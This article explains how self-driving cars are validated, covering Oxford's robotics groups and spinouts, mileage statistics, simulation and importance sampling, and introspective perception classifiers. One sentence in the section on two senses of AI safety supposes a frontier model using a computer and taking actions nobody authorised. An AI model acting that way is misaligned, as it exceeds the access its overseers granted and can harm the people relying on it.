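# How self-driving cars are shown to be safe: Oxford's robotics research and companies, and what frontier AI safety took from them

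## What it means to validate a self-driving car, and who did so around Oxford

A self-driving car has an automated driving system, hardware and software that together do all the driving without a person steering or watching the road. Engineers have built prototypes since the 1980s, and several companies now carry paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Showing that such a car drives well enough is a separate problem from building it. Serious crashes are rare per mile even for human drivers, so a regulator or an insurer can learn little from a clean record over a modest distance. Developers therefore also rely on recorded drives, simulation, tests of single components, trials on public roads with a safety driver (a trained person in the vehicle who can take over at any moment) and, once vehicles are in service, crash records.

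From the early 2010s, people in and around Oxford worked on most of these. The university's Oxford Mobile Robotics Group grew into the Oxford Robotics Institute. Two companies came out of the university, Oxa (formerly Oxbotica) and Latent Logic, which the American self-driving company Waymo later bought. FiveAI, a Cambridge firm with strong Oxford ties, now belongs to the German car-parts maker Bosch.

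### The driving stack, and a pedestrian behind a van

Most automated driving systems have been built as a driving stack, a chain of software modules for localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. Engineers split the work up for the same reasons as in any large piece of software. They can reuse modules, test them more easily, divide responsibility for them and interpret what they do, according to *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots* (Wulfmeier, 2018), a survey written at Oxford.

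Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph along a residential street. A delivery van is stopped at the kerb, and a pedestrian behind it is about to step into the road.

Localisation works out where the car is. The software picks out features in one sensor reading, such as the corner of a building, finds them again in the next, and uses their shift to compute how far the car has moved. Small errors add up over distance, so many systems also match sensor readings against a stored map. According to Wulfmeier, methods built on exact geometry still beat fully learned ones in 2018 at estimating a car's motion from camera images. In the example, localisation places the car in its lane and, with a map, gives the distance to the next junction.

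Perception turns raw sensor data into objects such as a van, a cyclist or a traffic sign. The data come from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with pulses of light. Neural networks have dominated this module for about a decade. Here perception detects the van but not the pedestrian, because the van blocks every line of sight to her. If her feet show beneath the van, or her head above its bonnet, the network may classify that fragment correctly, or it may miss it and still give a high confidence that the road is clear. Such confident errors are why researchers at Oxford took an interest in introspection, a perception system's ability to be uncertain when it is likely to be wrong.

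Prediction estimates where each object will go next, and it depends on tracking, which links detections over time. A tracker projects each known object forward and matches the projections to the newest detections. The classic tool is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate of an object's position and speed and corrects it with each measurement. Wulfmeier judges it sufficient in most common situations. It does worse in clutter and over longer horizons, where simple motion models, such as constant speed, become unreliable and matching by distance alone can attach a reappearing person to someone else's track. The pedestrian behind the van is harder to handle because she has no track. When she steps out, the tracker has to start one from one or two readings, so its estimate of her speed is poor. Another line of work, which includes a method called Deep Tracking, predicts whole future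 sensor readings instead of tracking a list of objects, though Wulfmeier reports that learning to do this had proved particularly difficult.

Planning chooses the car's path and speed, and in this example most of the safety has to come from here. A car that travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a constant rate *a* needs a distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. Take a reaction time of half a second and braking of 6 metres per second squared, both plausible on a dry road. At 30 mph the car needs about 22 metres; at 20 mph it needs about 11. If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the faster car hits her at roughly 10 mph and the slower one stops with room to spare. No improvement in detecting visible people closes that gap. The planner has to slow the car beside the van because somebody might be there.

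In 2018 a large share of the planners in use got such behaviour from hand-written rules. The alternative is imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour, without a hand-written goal. Human drivers often ease off beside parked vans, and a program can pick up the habit from recordings. With plain copying, however, a small error takes the car into a situation that the recordings do not cover, where the next error is likely to be larger, and the errors can keep growing. Wulfmeier describes one remedy for lane keeping, in which extra cameras on the sides of the vehicle supplied images of off-centre positions, each with a corrected steering command.

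Control, the last module, turns the planned path and speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

If the car does hit the pedestrian, investigators can examine each module of a modular stack. The perception network may have missed a visible foot, the planner may have held too high a speed, or the brakes may have come on late. In practice the fault can be hard to isolate, because an error in one module becomes an input to the next. Exame's *Wayve desafia Tesla e Waymo na corrida da direção autônoma* (2026), drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes an industry shift from rule-based systems and highly detailed maps towards "end-to-end" AI, in which one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions. The British company Wayve sells such a system, while Waymo and the Chinese firm Baidu use more conservative hybrids. Carmakers and regulators still disagree about how transparent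 and safe the end-to-end approach is, and Wulfmeier noted in 2018 that it is harder to interpret.

### Levels of automation and four terms of the trade

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the person must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system drives and the person may look away, but must take over when the system prompts them. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its stated conditions and, if something fails, brings the vehicle to a safe stop without help. A Level 5 system does the same with no limits on place or weather. The term "automated driving system" covers Levels 3 to 5.

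Popular accounts describe the SAE levels a little loosely. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* separates Level 2 from Level 3 by whether the driver or the manufacturer is liable. Each country's law decides liability, whereas the SAE levels only describe who does which part of the driving. Lofthouse (2023), in the Oxford alumni article *Oxa in the Driving Seat*, describes Level 4 as "full driverless capability in controlled areas", which is close, although a Level 4 taxi may well work in ordinary city traffic. The levels also don't rank safety, since a bad Level 4 system is more dangerous than a good Level 2 system with an attentive driver.

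A Level 4 vehicle is limited to its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather, time of day, other traffic) in which its makers intend it to work. Lofthouse gives an example from Oxa's business, an airport parking bus that runs the same loop at low speed, day and night, inside a highly controlled site. Its ODD is very narrow. Narrowing the ODD is the simplest way to make a safety claim easier to support, because it leaves fewer situations to test.

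Verification means checking that a system meets its written specification. If the specification caps the car at 20 mph beside any parked van, an engineer verifies the planner by running it past thousands of simulated vans and confirming that it never exceeds the cap.

Validation means checking that the system, and the specification itself, are good enough for use in the real world. A planner could pass every check against its specification and still hit a child who runs out 8 metres ahead, since a car at 20 mph needs about 11 metres to stop. Validation includes discovering this. It accounts for much of the difficulty of self-driving, because no procedure guarantees that engineers have written down the right rules, even though they can verify a rule exhaustively once it is written.

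A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The safety case for the parking bus might be that low speed, a fixed route and an automatic stop on sensor failure together keep the risk to passengers and staff acceptably low, with test records supporting each step.

Oxford helped apply this last idea to cars early on. The University of Oxford's *Creating vehicles that drive themselves* traces the UK's code of practice for autonomous vehicles to an "Oxford Safety Case" that researchers developed at the university's Begbroke science park and trialled with the Department for Transport. Oxford University Innovation's *Oxa* describes the company as the first in autonomy anywhere to have the British Standards Institution successfully assess its safety case. Both claims come from interested parties, the first from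 the university and the second from its commercialisation company.

### The four organisations

| Organisation | Founded | Founders | Main product | Present owner or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Robotics Institute | 2016, from a research group dating to 2003 | Paul Newman led the earlier group; Ingmar Posner was founding director | Robotics research and field trials | Part of the University of Oxford |
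| Oxa (Oxbotica until 2023) | 2014 | Paul Newman and Ingmar Posner | Oxa Driver, self-driving software for industrial and commercial fleets | Independent company with outside investors |
| Latent Logic | About 2017 | Shimon Whiteson and João Messias | Simulated road users that behave like real ones | Waymo, since 2019 |
| FiveAI | 2015 or 2016 | Stan Boland and others, mostly from the chip industry | Cloud platform for developing and testing driving software | Bosch, which announced the purchase in 2022 |

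Some of these dates vary between sources. The Royal Anniversary Trust's *University of Oxford* gives 2016 for the institute's start, which fits the tenth-anniversary lecture in September 2026 listed in the university's *Jenkin lecture and Alumni Weekend 2026*. The university's page on Newman's work gives 2017 for the institute and 2015 for Oxbotica, but the Oxbotica date cannot be right because Oxford University Innovation (2014) announced the firm on 3 November 2014. For FiveAI, Built In's *Five AI* gives 2015 and AI Business' *Bosch acquires self-driving company Five AI* (2022) gives 2016. Latent Logic's date is inferred from the date of its sale and Whiteson's reference to progress "in just two years" in the University of Oxford's *Waymo acquires Latent Logic to accelerate progress towards safe, driverless vehicles*.

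The organisations also differ in what they tried to show. The Mobile Robotics Group wanted a vehicle that could find its way without beacons or other special infrastructure. The institute that followed now works on many projects besides cars, from nuclear sites to a survey of Loch Ness. Oxa chose planned, repeatable routes over open city driving. It raised $103 million in March 2026 (finanzen.at, *Investment in autonomes Fahren*, 2026). Latent Logic, a spinout from the computer science department, used imitation learning to build simulated motorists, cyclists and pedestrians for testing self-driving cars.

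FiveAI had its headquarters in Cambridge and did not spin out of Oxford, though people sometimes take it for an Oxford company. Its connection to Oxford was through research staff. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Philip Torr FREng* gives Torr's post as "Five AI/RAEng Research Chair in Computer Vision, University of Oxford". Torr runs the Torr Vision Group, a large computer vision laboratory in Oxford's engineering department. Five AI's *Our People* lists him first among its advisers, and the Australian Centre for Robotic Vision's *Philip Torr* describes him as the firm's chief scientific adviser.

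FiveAI's tie to Oxford survived its sale to Bosch. Puneet Dokania, a senior researcher in Torr's group, also leads work at Bosch on large learned models for driving, and describes himself as based at "Five AI Oxford". The company had ties to other universities too. Its head of prediction and motion planning, Ram Ramamoorthy, was on the faculty at Edinburgh, and its advisers included Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London, who leads a group on the verification of autonomous systems. The FiveAI name also remains in use. *Five AI wins UK CAM Pathfinder funding for AV simulation tech* (Vimal, 2026) reported in August that the company had won government money, from a £150 million programme, to develop simulation for testing autonomous vehicles.

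### Two senses of "AI safety"

People who work on self-driving cars and people who work on large language models mean different things by "AI safety".

In the engineering sense, AI safety means keeping a known machine from harming people while it does a known task. For a self-driving car, the task is driving within a stated ODD and the harm is mostly collision. The pedestrian behind the van is a typical problem because engineers can describe the hazard before it occurs, vary the distances and speeds, and compare the result with what a competent human driver would have done.

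The other sense of AI safety is keeping general-purpose models from causing harm, either through misuse or through their own conduct. The main concern is frontier models, those at or near the highest capability available at their time. Misuse includes getting a model's help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A model's own conduct could cause harm if, for instance, it is using a computer for a task and takes actions that nobody authorised.

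The two communities overlap in Oxford, and some researchers work in both. When Torr won a national AI fellowship, he told the University of Oxford that he wanted to make the neural networks in technologies such as autonomous vehicles "more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference", which is close to the engineering sense. The Torr Vision Group, which began in computer vision, now names AI safety as one of its main areas of application. In 2023 Dokania published a paper with Kemal Oksuz and Tom Joy on object detectors that reliably estimate their own uncertainty, the sort of component a self-driving system needs. A year later the three, with Torr and others, published a study of safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests.

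## Statistical theory: how many miles would prove a car safe

The most direct evidence that a car drives safely would be a long record without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that record would have to be. Their human benchmark was the 2013 death rate for all American road traffic, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Google had test-driven its cars about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report. Ordinary traffic would cause about 0.014 deaths over that distance, so the absence of deaths in Google's record was almost no evidence that its cars were safe.

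### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car has the same probability *F* of a fatal failure in every mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. A tester who wants to rule out a rate of *F* or worse with confidence *C* needs a distance so long that a car this bad would get through it cleanly with probability of only 1 − *C*:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(1 − *F*).

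Because *F* is tiny, ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F*, and the formula becomes

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*F*.

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3.0, and dividing that by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would cover that distance in about 12.5 years.

The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly as deadly as the benchmark would pass the test 5% of the time. It does not mean that a car which passed has a 95% probability of being safe. A car twice as safe as human drivers would still have a 78% chance of failing, because it would be that likely to have at least one death in 275 million miles.

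A developer whose car does sometimes kill people has to show that it does so less often than human drivers, and this takes much longer. If the car's true rate is *λ* and the human rate is *H*, Kalra and Paddock need

*n* = *λ* × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(*H* − *λ*))²

miles, where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. For a car 20% better than human drivers, this comes to about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. The gap between the two rates enters as a square, so modest improvements are extremely expensive to show. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

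Less serious events are more frequent and need fewer miles. The table gives the report's figures.

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the benchmark, with no failures, at 95% confidence | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, at 95% confidence | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
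| Rate 20% better than human drivers, at 95% confidence and with an 80% chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

This is why comparisons between driverless fleets and human drivers rely on injuries and crashes, though people don't report every crash. The human benchmark, the American road death rate, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock treated it as fixed and exactly known, which makes their estimates of the miles needed optimistic. They also note that a regulator might accept fewer miles if the car only had to be not much worse than human drivers.

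### What the formula assumes, and what a software update does to it

The formula assumes that the software stays the same over the whole distance, that the test miles are typical of later use, and that failures are independent. Real test programmes violate all three assumptions to some degree. A company that tests mostly on dry suburban streets by day learns little about wet city centres at night, however many miles it logs. Failures also cluster, because if low sun blinds the cameras at one junction, every car that passes at that hour meets the same hazard. A hundred cars circling one district therefore yield less information than their total mileage suggests. The deaths counted in the benchmark are not independent either, since one crash can kill several people.

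Software updates are a bigger problem because, on a strict reading, each new version resets the mile count to zero. The RAND fleet of 100 cars covers about 22 million miles a year, so if its developer releases new software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles. A month without a death then rules out, at 95% confidence, only death rates above roughly 164 per 100 million miles. That is 150 times the human benchmark and not far below American drivers' rate of reported crashes of any kind.

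The formula starts from complete ignorance, so it leaves out everything engineers knew about a car before a small patch, though few of them would accept that the patch erases that knowledge. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked the RAND problem with colleagues calls this starting point unrealistic, because nobody would develop a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The alternative is to start with a probability that the car is good and use Bayes' rule to update it as the car accumulates miles.

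Suppose engineers are 90% sure, from other evidence, that a car's death rate is 0.5 per 100 million miles, and think that otherwise it is 10. After 30 million miles without a death, their confidence rises to more than 99%. If the alternative rate is instead 2, about twice the human rate, the same 30 million miles raise their confidence only to 93%, and colleagues who started at 50% reach 61%. A clean record of this length is strong evidence against a terrible car but does little to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure, as the researcher acknowledges. Later work by the same people deals with changes to the car or its use, though the researcher thinks strong claims remain hard to prove.

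### Three tasks for simulated testing

Simulation can avoid the need to drive so many miles, because engineers can choose what to simulate. They usually test with a scenario, which describes a traffic situation and has adjustable details such as speeds and distances. For the pedestrian behind the van, the details might be her walking speed, the moment she steps out and the error in the car's estimate of her position. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) call these details disturbances in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. A model *p*(*x*) gives the probability of each set of disturbances *x* in real traffic. In black-box testing, the tester supplies inputs and observes what the car does, without using knowledge of its internals.

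The survey divides the work into three tasks. Falsification is the search for any *x* that makes the car fail. Most random trials end nowhere near a collision, so search algorithms commonly use the miss distance, the closest approach between the car and the other road user, to steer towards danger. The result is useful for debugging and carries no information about frequency, since a pedestrian who leaps out two metres ahead of the bumper will defeat any planner. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing *x* with the highest *p*(*x*), which helps a developer decide what to fix first. Failure probability estimation adds up the probability of all the failing cases:

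*P*(fail) = E[1 if *x* leads to a failure, otherwise 0], with *x* drawn from *p*.

Of the three results, only the failure probability can be compared with a human benchmark. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems (2023)* argues for focusing on it, because an estimator has to find failures and can then rank them by likelihood.

An experiment on a commercial self-driving truck illustrates how different these tasks are. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle cutting in ahead of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Plain random sampling produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which by the zero-failure formula rules out only collision probabilities above about 0.15%.

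They then tried adaptive stress testing, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose position errors that are both plausible and harmful. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but it tended to settle on a single pattern of failure, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals (2024)* describes as a drawback of falsification methods generally. A second method used a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of its 300 runs, but those collisions were more varied and much more likely under the assumed distribution of errors. Of the nine, four were physically unavoidable given the truck's brakes and five were the planner's fault.

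The 94.6% measures how well the program found failures, not how often the truck would crash. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* therefore also scores a method on how well the failures it finds match the common real ones and how much of the variety of real failures it captures.

### Importance sampling, and how a bad sampler misleads

Like road testing, estimating a small failure probability by plain sampling is slow because failures are rare. The relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed, so a 10% error requires about 100 failures. If one scenario in a million ends in failure, that takes about 100 million runs.

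Importance sampling draws scenarios from a different distribution *q*, in which dangerous ones are common, and corrects for this afterwards. Each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the ratio of its real probability to its probability under the sampler, a correction that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, apply to rare outputs of language models. The estimate from *N* runs is

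*P*(fail) ≈ (1/*N*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed.

Suppose the sampler produces failures in 1% of runs and makes every failing scenario 10,000 times more common. Each failure then has a weight of 1/10,000. Ten thousand runs contain about 100 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 10⁻⁴/10⁴ = 10⁻⁶, and the relative error is again about 10%. Without the sampler, the tester would need 10,000 times as many runs to get the same relative error.

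Real samplers don't make all failures more likely by the same factor. Suppose failures have a true rate of one in a million, split equally between cars cutting in and pedestrians stepping out from behind vans. If the sampler produces cut-in failures in 1% of runs but never produces a pedestrian failure, the estimate settles at 0.5 per million, half the true rate. More runs only narrow the error bar around the wrong number.

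An estimate is unbiased if the sampler gives some probability to every scenario that could end in failure, but an unbiased estimate can still mislead. If the pedestrian failures do occur, but only once in 100 million runs, each carries a weight of 50. Nearly every batch of 10,000 runs contains none of them and gives 0.5 per million, as before. About one batch in 10,000 contains one, and gives roughly 5,000 per million. The average over all batches is exactly right, but a single batch is almost always too low. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems (2025)* criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical or other evidence of their validity, and this example shows one reason such evidence is needed.

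With multilevel splitting, also known as subset simulation, the tester doesn't have to guess a good sampler in one step. The tester breaks a rare failure into a chain of less rare events, such as a miss distance below ten metres, then below five given that it was below ten, and so on down to contact. Six steps, each with a probability of one in ten, give a combined probability of one in a million. In the ideal case, about 32,000 runs spread over the six steps estimate that probability with a 10% error. After each step, the program keeps the most dangerous runs, copies them and varies the copies slightly to start the next step. According to *From Research to Practice (2026)*, a review of industrial testing, practitioners already use such techniques and say the key limitation is the very large number of details in a realistic scenario. Developers can also reduce the computation each run needs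 by replacing a slow component with a surrogate model, a small, fast model that imitates it.

The same correction could in principle apply on real roads. A company might send its test cars to difficult junctions more often than ordinary driving would, then give less weight to what happens there. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk (2025)* suggests importance sampling as a mathematical basis for this.

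### Accelerated testing on a simulated highway

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to flowing traffic. The University of Michigan team built simulated traffic from large recordings of human driving. Most of the surrounding cars behaved normally throughout, but at chosen moments a neural network could make one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a probability it had learned. To train the network, the researchers discarded moments when other cars' actions could barely affect the chance of a crash, which removed 99.78% of the time steps on a two-lane highway.

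Each test was a 400-metre drive. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic but an average of only 91,000 in the altered traffic, a reduction of about 2,100 times. Crashes occurred in 0.32% of the altered tests, against about 1.6 in 10 million ordinary ones. After weighting, the altered tests agreed with the ordinary ones on the overall crash rate and on crash types and severities. With crashes in 0.32% of tests, about 9,000 tests would have been enough if every crash had carried the same weight, so the learned sampler needed about ten times as many tests as an ideal one.

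In one version of the experiment, the sampling network learned only from tests it had generated. It made crashes increasingly frequent during training, which looked like progress, but then underestimated the crash rate. A network can't discover that a manoeuvre causes crashes if it never tries it. The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy that attempted a dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

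Feng and colleagues then drove a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks among simulated vehicles. The tests reached the same 30% precision after 156 runs on a highway track and 117 on an urban one. The team calculated that ordinary testing would need more than 20 million runs on each track. However, the track tests used simplified traffic models, and the car received the simulated vehicles' positions by radio, so the result covers planning and control but not perception.

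In October 2026 several of the same researchers proposed making such a test half of an independent assessment. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) pair it with a set of prepared scenarios at several levels of risk, similar to a driving-licence exam. They cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that holds generally, a test that mostly samples unusual or dangerous situations will miss many of the failures that matter.

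Every estimate of this kind also depends on the accuracy of *p*, the model of ordinary traffic. An error in *p* makes the weights wrong, and running more simulations will not reveal it. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors (2026)* finds that existing simulations of dangerous situations are biased in both how road users behave and how often situations arise, and uses records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic.

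## Experiments on recorded drives: when perception fails and whether the car can tell

Simulated tests like the highway one above tend to leave out perception, and recorded drives fill part of that gap. A team drives a car along real streets, records everything its sensors pick up, and then runs perception software on the recording. It can test every new version of the software on the same images, so it doesn't have to start collecting evidence from scratch after an update, as it does with road miles.

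The Mobile Robotics Group at Oxford, under Paul Newman and Ingmar Posner, based much of its work in the 2010s on a car that drove the same streets for months. The group wanted to know when perception fails, and whether software could flag a failure before the car acted on it. Most of the algorithms in these experiments are now obsolete, and their scores are not a guide to current systems, but the reasoning has held up better.

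### A year on one route

The group's RobotCar was an electric Nissan LEAF with enough extra sensors and computing power to drive itself. *1 Year, 1000km* (Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, 2016) describes the dataset the car collected between May 2014 and December 2015. It drove 1,010 km in central Oxford, mostly by repeating a 10 km route more than 100 times, about twice a week. Its six cameras, three lidar scanners and satellite positioning unit produced 23 terabytes of data, including nearly 20 million images.

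The team chose when to drive so that the recordings would include heavy rain, snow, direct sun, dusk, night and busy traffic. It labelled each drive by its conditions so that other researchers could, for example, download only the night drives. Roadworks changed parts of the route during the recording period, including one junction where a roundabout replaced the traffic lights.

Testing localisation on these recordings also requires knowing where the car really was. Its positioning unit drifted where satellite reception was poor, and Maddern and colleagues advised against treating its output as ground truth. *Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (2020) supplied more accurate positions for 72 of the drives, calculated using a fixed base station. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (2019) added 32 drives from January 2019, totalling 280 km on the same route, with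 a scanning radar on the car.

The original dataset covers about 630 miles, far too little to serve as a road test, since ordinary American traffic would have about 0.001 reported crashes over that distance. It is useful because it records the same places a hundred times, so a researcher can hold the street constant and see how rain or darkness affects the software.

### Experience-based navigation

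A car that localises by camera compares its current images with a stored map. A map made on a sunny June afternoon may share almost no usable features with the same street on a wet December night. Churchill and Newman published a remedy in 2013, experience-based navigation, which stores several appearances of the same place instead of a single map. *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes the system as the group later used it.

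On a first drive, the software picks out landmarks in the camera images, such as the corner of a window, and stores them and their relative positions in a graph, which forms one "experience" of the route. On a later drive, the software looks up the stored experiences near the car's estimated position and tries to match the live image to them. A match gives the car's position and orientation relative to that earlier drive. When too few experiences match, the software saves the current drive as a new experience. A street that looks different in summer, in snow and at night therefore gets a separate experience for each, but a hundred similar drives on dull afternoons add very little.

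The car has to localise many times a second, and matching against every stored experience takes time, so Linegar and others in the group worked on picking out the few most likely to match.

The method was also useful for studying failure. If a live image matches one from an earlier drive well enough to localise the car, a pedestrian detector will probably behave similarly on both. Gurău and colleagues based one of their experiments on that assumption.

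### Why precision and recall are not enough

Engineers usually grade a detector by precision, the share of its detections that are real, and recall, the share of real objects it detects. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues argued that a robot needs more than this, because neither measure accounts for how confident the detector was when it was wrong.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 10 people in every 100. For the people they miss, detector A gives a probability of about 40% that somebody is there, and detector B gives 1 in 10,000. Both figures are below the 50% needed to count as a detection, so the detectors have the same recall. Now suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping for no reason. To minimize expected harm, a car should drive on only when the probability of a pedestrian is below 1 in 1,001. The car would therefore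 stop for all ten missed people with detector A and for none of them with detector B.

Detector A has introspection and detector B lacks it. Grimmett and colleagues illustrated introspection with a traffic light that all five of their classifiers mistook for background. Three made the mistake with high confidence. The other two, both Gaussian process classifiers, made it with high uncertainty, which would have given the car a chance to slow down, look again or ask a person.

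Their measure of uncertainty was normalised entropy. For a yes-or-no question to which a classifier gives the probability *p*, it is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

*H* is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1 when it assigns even odds to two classes. A probability of 99% gives an *H* of 0.08, and 90% gives 0.47. With more than two classes, the sum runs over all of them and the base of the logarithm becomes the number of classes, which keeps the maximum at 1.

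### One boundary or many

Some types of classifier give a better indication than others of when they may be wrong, because training examples rarely settle where the boundary between two classes lies. If a few dozen points of each class sit on a sheet of paper, many lines will separate them. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the line that leaves the widest gap on either side and discards the rest. Its confidence grows with distance from that line, even far out on the sheet where it has no examples.

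A Gaussian process classifier averages over all the boundaries that fit the data, giving more weight to the likelier ones. Near the training examples the boundaries agree, so the average is confident, but they diverge further away. If four equally plausible boundaries give an unfamiliar object probabilities of 99%, 90%, 20% and 5%, their average is about 54% and *H* is almost 1. A classifier that used only the first boundary would report 99%. A random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees trained on random parts of the data, achieves a similar effect more roughly.

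To test this, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016), trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, using 200 images of each. All seven classified 400 new images of these signs correctly. The researchers then showed the classifiers five other types of sign, such as "roadworks ahead" and "keep left". Neither answer could be correct for these, so a good classifier should have been unsure.

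LogitBoost, which combines many small decision trees into a single boundary, was much more confident on the five unfamiliar signs than the non-linear Gaussian process classifier. Its average *H* on those signs was between 0.01 and 0.06, about the level of a classifier that is more than 99% sure, while the Gaussian process classifier's averages were between 0.55 and 0.93. The perfect scores on the ordinary test did not reveal this difference.

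All the classifiers did poorly on the 70 km/h sign, on which they were most confident. Grimmett and colleagues attribute this to the sign's resemblance to the lorry sign. Averaging over boundaries helps only if an unfamiliar object is far from the training examples by the classifier's own measure of similarity, and they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this.

### The count of catastrophic decisions, and its correction

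The same researchers then used each classifier to choose between going and stopping. They set the penalty for a needless stop at 1 and raised the penalty for driving into an obstacle from 1 to 10,000,000. The images showed traffic lights in Paris, pedestrians and cars. They trained each classifier on only a few hundred images so that errors that would be very rare in a mature system would show up in a test of manageable size.

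The better classifiers scored about the same on the usual measures. On the pedestrian images, the non-linear Gaussian process classifier had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 87.4%, while the non-linear SVM had 95.9% and 86.9%. But the paper's opening figure shows that the classifiers differed in how many catastrophic decisions they made. The linear SVM made 44, the non-linear SVM 17, and LogitBoost 10, while the random forest and the three Gaussian process classifiers made none.

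The four researchers later withdrew that count in a corrigendum. The step that turned SVM scores into probabilities never returned a value between roughly one in a million and 0.25%, and some results that belonged in this range came out below one in a million instead. At a cost ratio as high as 1,000, a car should stop for a 0.2% chance of a pedestrian, but it will drive on if the software reports the chance as less than one in a million. Part of the SVMs' bad record therefore came from settings in the calibration software.

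The corrigendum repeats the experiment with the blind spot removed and more runs. The SVMs made better decisions than before, especially the non-linear one. The linear Gaussian process classifier, which had made no catastrophic decisions in the first count, now made some on the car images. Classifiers that average over many boundaries still tended to be less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to affect their decisions consistently. None of the seven classifiers performed well on all three sets of images. The random forest avoided the worst errors only by having low confidence in nearly all its predictions.

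Grimmett and colleagues also added two imaginary classifiers, each wrong 25% of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong whether or not it was confident, and the other made mistakes only when its probability was near 50%. At every cost ratio, the second classifier's total cost was no higher than the first's, and it was often much lower. The case for wanting introspection therefore held up, but the claim that choosing the right type of classifier would provide it did not.

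### A success record for each place

Another way to anticipate failure is to use the classifier's past performance at the same place instead of its confidence. The group had noticed that its detectors worked very well in some places and kept failing in others. In 2016, *Fit for Purpose?* by Gurău, Tong and Posner proposed a performance record of the detector's successes and failures at every point on a route. The longer study in 2017 extended the idea, and by then Tong had joined Oxbotica.

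The group called its aim "autonomy on offer", meaning that the car offers to drive only where its perception can reasonably be expected to work, and a person drives everywhere else.

The record for a place starts with a question about *θ*, the probability that a detection there is correct. Before the first visit, every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Statisticians write this starting point as Beta(1, 1). Each correct detection of a pedestrian then adds one to the first number. Each false alarm and each missed pedestrian adds one to the second. After *k* successes in *n* observations, the record is

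Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*).

Eight successes in ten give Beta(9, 3), so the best estimate of *θ* is 9/12, or 75%. The record also determines how certain that estimate is, which affects the decision. The designer sets a threshold *τ* and treats the detector as failing wherever *θ* is below it. The car can wrongly judge the detector to be failing or to be working, and both errors have consequences.

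| | Detector is failing here | Detector is working here |
|---|---|---|
| Car offers autonomy | *L*(offer) | 0 |
| Car denies autonomy | 0 | *L*(deny) |

Let *P* be the probability, according to the record, that *θ* is below *τ*. Offering has an expected cost of *P* × *L*(offer), and denying has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × *L*(deny). The car should deny autonomy when

*L*(offer)/*L*(deny) > (1 − *P*)/*P*.

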